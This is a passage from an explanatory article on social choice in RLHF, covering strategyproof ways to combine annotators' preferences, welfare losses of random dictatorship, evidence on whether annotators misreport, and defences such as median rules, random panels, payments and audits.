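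Preventing every lie that would benefit an annotator can also reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorems to prove that, with k annotators and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the achievable welfare. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them rate the same compromise at 0.99. The compromise has a total utility of 99, but a random dictatorship never picks it and achieves a total of only about 1.

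### A remedy based on medians

To escape this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption: the developer can set the average amount of each feature independently, anywhere between a minimum and a maximum. Their method then has three steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's own answers, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. The margins of error turn this into a range of possible medians.
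3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

If the estimates were exact, the chosen policy would have as much as possible of every feature with a positive median and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. An annotator who wants more detailed answers, for example, couldn't turn a negative median for detail positive by exaggerating that preference, and understating it could only lower the median, so honesty would be the best strategy. With limited data, estimation errors can let annotators gain by misreporting their preferences. The gain is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so collecting four times as many comparisons from each annotator halves the bound. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, and κ is larger when those comparisons provide little information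 about some of the possible policies.

The assumption that a developer can set each feature of an answer separately is strong. For example, a biology answer can't become much more detailed without also becoming more hazardous.

The bound on lost welfare has two terms, which grow as √(d/k) and k√(d/n). With 100 annotators and ten features, reducing the second term to 0.1 would take 10 million comparisons from each person, ignoring constant factors. Because this is an upper bound, the method may need far less data in practice. The first term should vanish as more annotators join, but only if the median weight approaches the mean, which need not happen when preferences are lopsided. In the earlier 90–10 example, where the minority feels far more strongly, the median favours A and the mean favours B, however many people take part.

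### The impact of a deployed system

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, which Wojtowicz and colleagues posted in August 2026, leaves aside the problem of estimating preferences and asks which ways of combining reported preferences are strategyproof. Utilities are again weighted sums of features. The deployed system faces a stream of queries, each a choice between two replies. If α is the difference between the replies' features, a system with parameters θ picks the first reply with probability σ(α · θ), where σ is the logistic function. The system's *impact* is

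ψ(θ) = the average over queries of α × (σ(α · θ) − ½)

The impact ψ is a list of numbers, one per feature, showing how much more of that feature the system delivers than a coin flip would. A person with weights θₙ gains θₙ · ψ compared with the coin flip, so the impact is all one needs to know about the system to calculate everyone's welfare. The achievable impacts form a convex solid, and total welfare is highest at the point of this solid that lies furthest in the direction of the average weights.

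Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a mechanism is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite impact from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. This condition is hard to use directly, so they identify a family of mechanisms that meets it, *voting by issues*. These mechanisms settle each query separately and use only which reply each person prefers. An extra vote for a reply must never reduce its chance of being chosen, and a unanimous vote must decide the query. A person's welfare is a sum with one term per query, and an honest vote is best for every term, so nobody gains by lying.

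This family includes majority voting on each query and random dictatorship. Gibbard's theorem applies when people can have any preferences over outcomes, but this model allows only weighted sums, so the theorem doesn't rule out the other members. A developer also doesn't have to draw a person at random each time, because a single set of parameters can match each person's average welfare under random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as desired.

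Ordinary RLHF has the same effect as answering each query by copying a randomly chosen annotator, provided that training and deployment involve the same mix of queries. It is therefore strategyproof if annotators always click the reply they prefer. But when their clicks are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, annotators can gain by exaggerating their preferences. For example, an annotator whose utility is 1 higher for one reply than for the other would normally choose it 73 per cent of the time, but could gain by choosing it every time.

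This result is consistent with the successful lie in the biology example, where the 25 answer without noise, because the two systems use the scores differently. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the system chooses between two replies according to the fitted probabilities, so the 25 would only lose by marking F above R. In the biology example, training with β at 10 concentrates probability on the reply with the highest score overall, which makes it worth giving up R to get F's score above G's.

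To estimate the cost of strategyproofness, the researchers fitted weights to people's choices in four datasets. They then compared a random dictatorship, with equal chances for everyone, with the policy that maximises total welfare:

| Dataset | Welfare lost (%) | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7 | 0.66 |
| Replies from language models | 26.0 | 0.60 |
| Distribution of donated food | 31.0 | 0.52 |
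| Self-driving car dilemmas | 41.8 | 0.41 |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. The food data came from only 19 people. In theory, the loss has no upper limit. In the 90–10 example, a random dictatorship picks A 90 per cent of the time, so it does worse on average than a coin flip.

For the theorems to apply exactly, the developer must keep the features fixed and train a final linear layer. Even when utility curved with each feature, deploying a system as if utilities were linear reduced welfare by at most 4 per cent of the achievable level.

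### Do annotators actually lie?

The evidence so far shows that manipulation is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed examples, and Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated welfare from answers they treated as honest. Neither group observed anyone trying to steer a model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labelers may be strategic, ideologically motivated, or merely inattentive.

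*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of unreliable answers. Removing highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data reversed the majority's judgement about harm on 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

A paid annotator comparing assigned pairs probably has little to gain from lying. The incentive is greater when a developer invites the public to vote under a published rule or trains on users' ratings, because a company or campaign can then organise its supporters.

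### What each defence gives up

One defence is to ask only questions where people can't gain by answering dishonestly. If a safety rule has already excluded the full answer, a majority vote between guidance and refusal gives nobody a reason to lie, though people may still lie when setting the safety rule. When there are several yes-or-no issues, *voting by committees* decides each one separately, and an issue passes if the group supporting it is large enough. The Stanford chapter explains that this is strategyproof if preferences are *separable*, meaning that a person's view on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome of the others. If someone would allow detailed answers only if the system also checks users' credentials, their preferences aren't separable. Even with separable preferences, voting by committees can produce a result that everybody likes less than some other possible result.

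Medians protect a vote on a single scale, such as a risk limit, when preferences are single-peaked, but they ignore how strongly people feel.

Letting one randomly chosen person decide removes the incentive to lie, but can miss a compromise that everyone likes. Another option is to choose a panel at random. An organised group making up 1 per cent of the public could swamp an open online poll, but would expect only one seat on a random panel of 100. Panellists can still gain by lying, and a small panel may not represent the public well.

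A developer can also limit each person's influence. Capping the number of labels per person stops one prolific annotator from dominating, but not a group that coordinates. Scaling everyone's weight vector to the same length would stop the lone annotator who exaggerates an irrelevant feature. It wouldn't stop the one who pretends to dislike clarity, because reply B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50. It would also give no extra influence to people who honestly care more.

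Community Notes, which adds context to social media posts, limits the influence of blocs of raters. According to the Stanford chapter, the system estimates how much of each rating reflects the rater's ideology and shows a note only if it scores well with that part removed. One side can't get a note shown just by rating it highly, but an accurate note that the other side dislikes may never appear.

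Payments can give people a reason to answer honestly. The economics survey describes charges based on the *VCG mechanism*, which makes people pay for the loss their reports cause others, and *peer prediction*, which bases payments on other people's answers when nobody knows the right one. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Paying people for matching others could also lead those with minority views to guess what the majority will say. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies how a rule for repeated tasks could give honest workers more influence or payment in the long run. Such a scheme needs something to check answers against, which is hard to find when people disagree about values.

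Audits can check both the people giving answers and the rule that combines them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes filtering and weighting comparisons from unvetted users by a measure of quality. Quality checks can catch careless answers but may miss someone who lies consistently. The results of Ghafouri and colleagues show how much removing people can change the outcome.

To test the rule itself, an auditor can simulate a population with known preferences, change one group's answers and calculate how much that group gains. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a similar test for learned auctions, where *regret* is the most a bidder could gain by misreporting. They warn that a weak search for profitable lies can underestimate regret and make a rule look safer than it is. In the biology example, a search that tried false reports only from individuals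 would find nothing wrong with Borda's rule, because it takes six people to change the winner.
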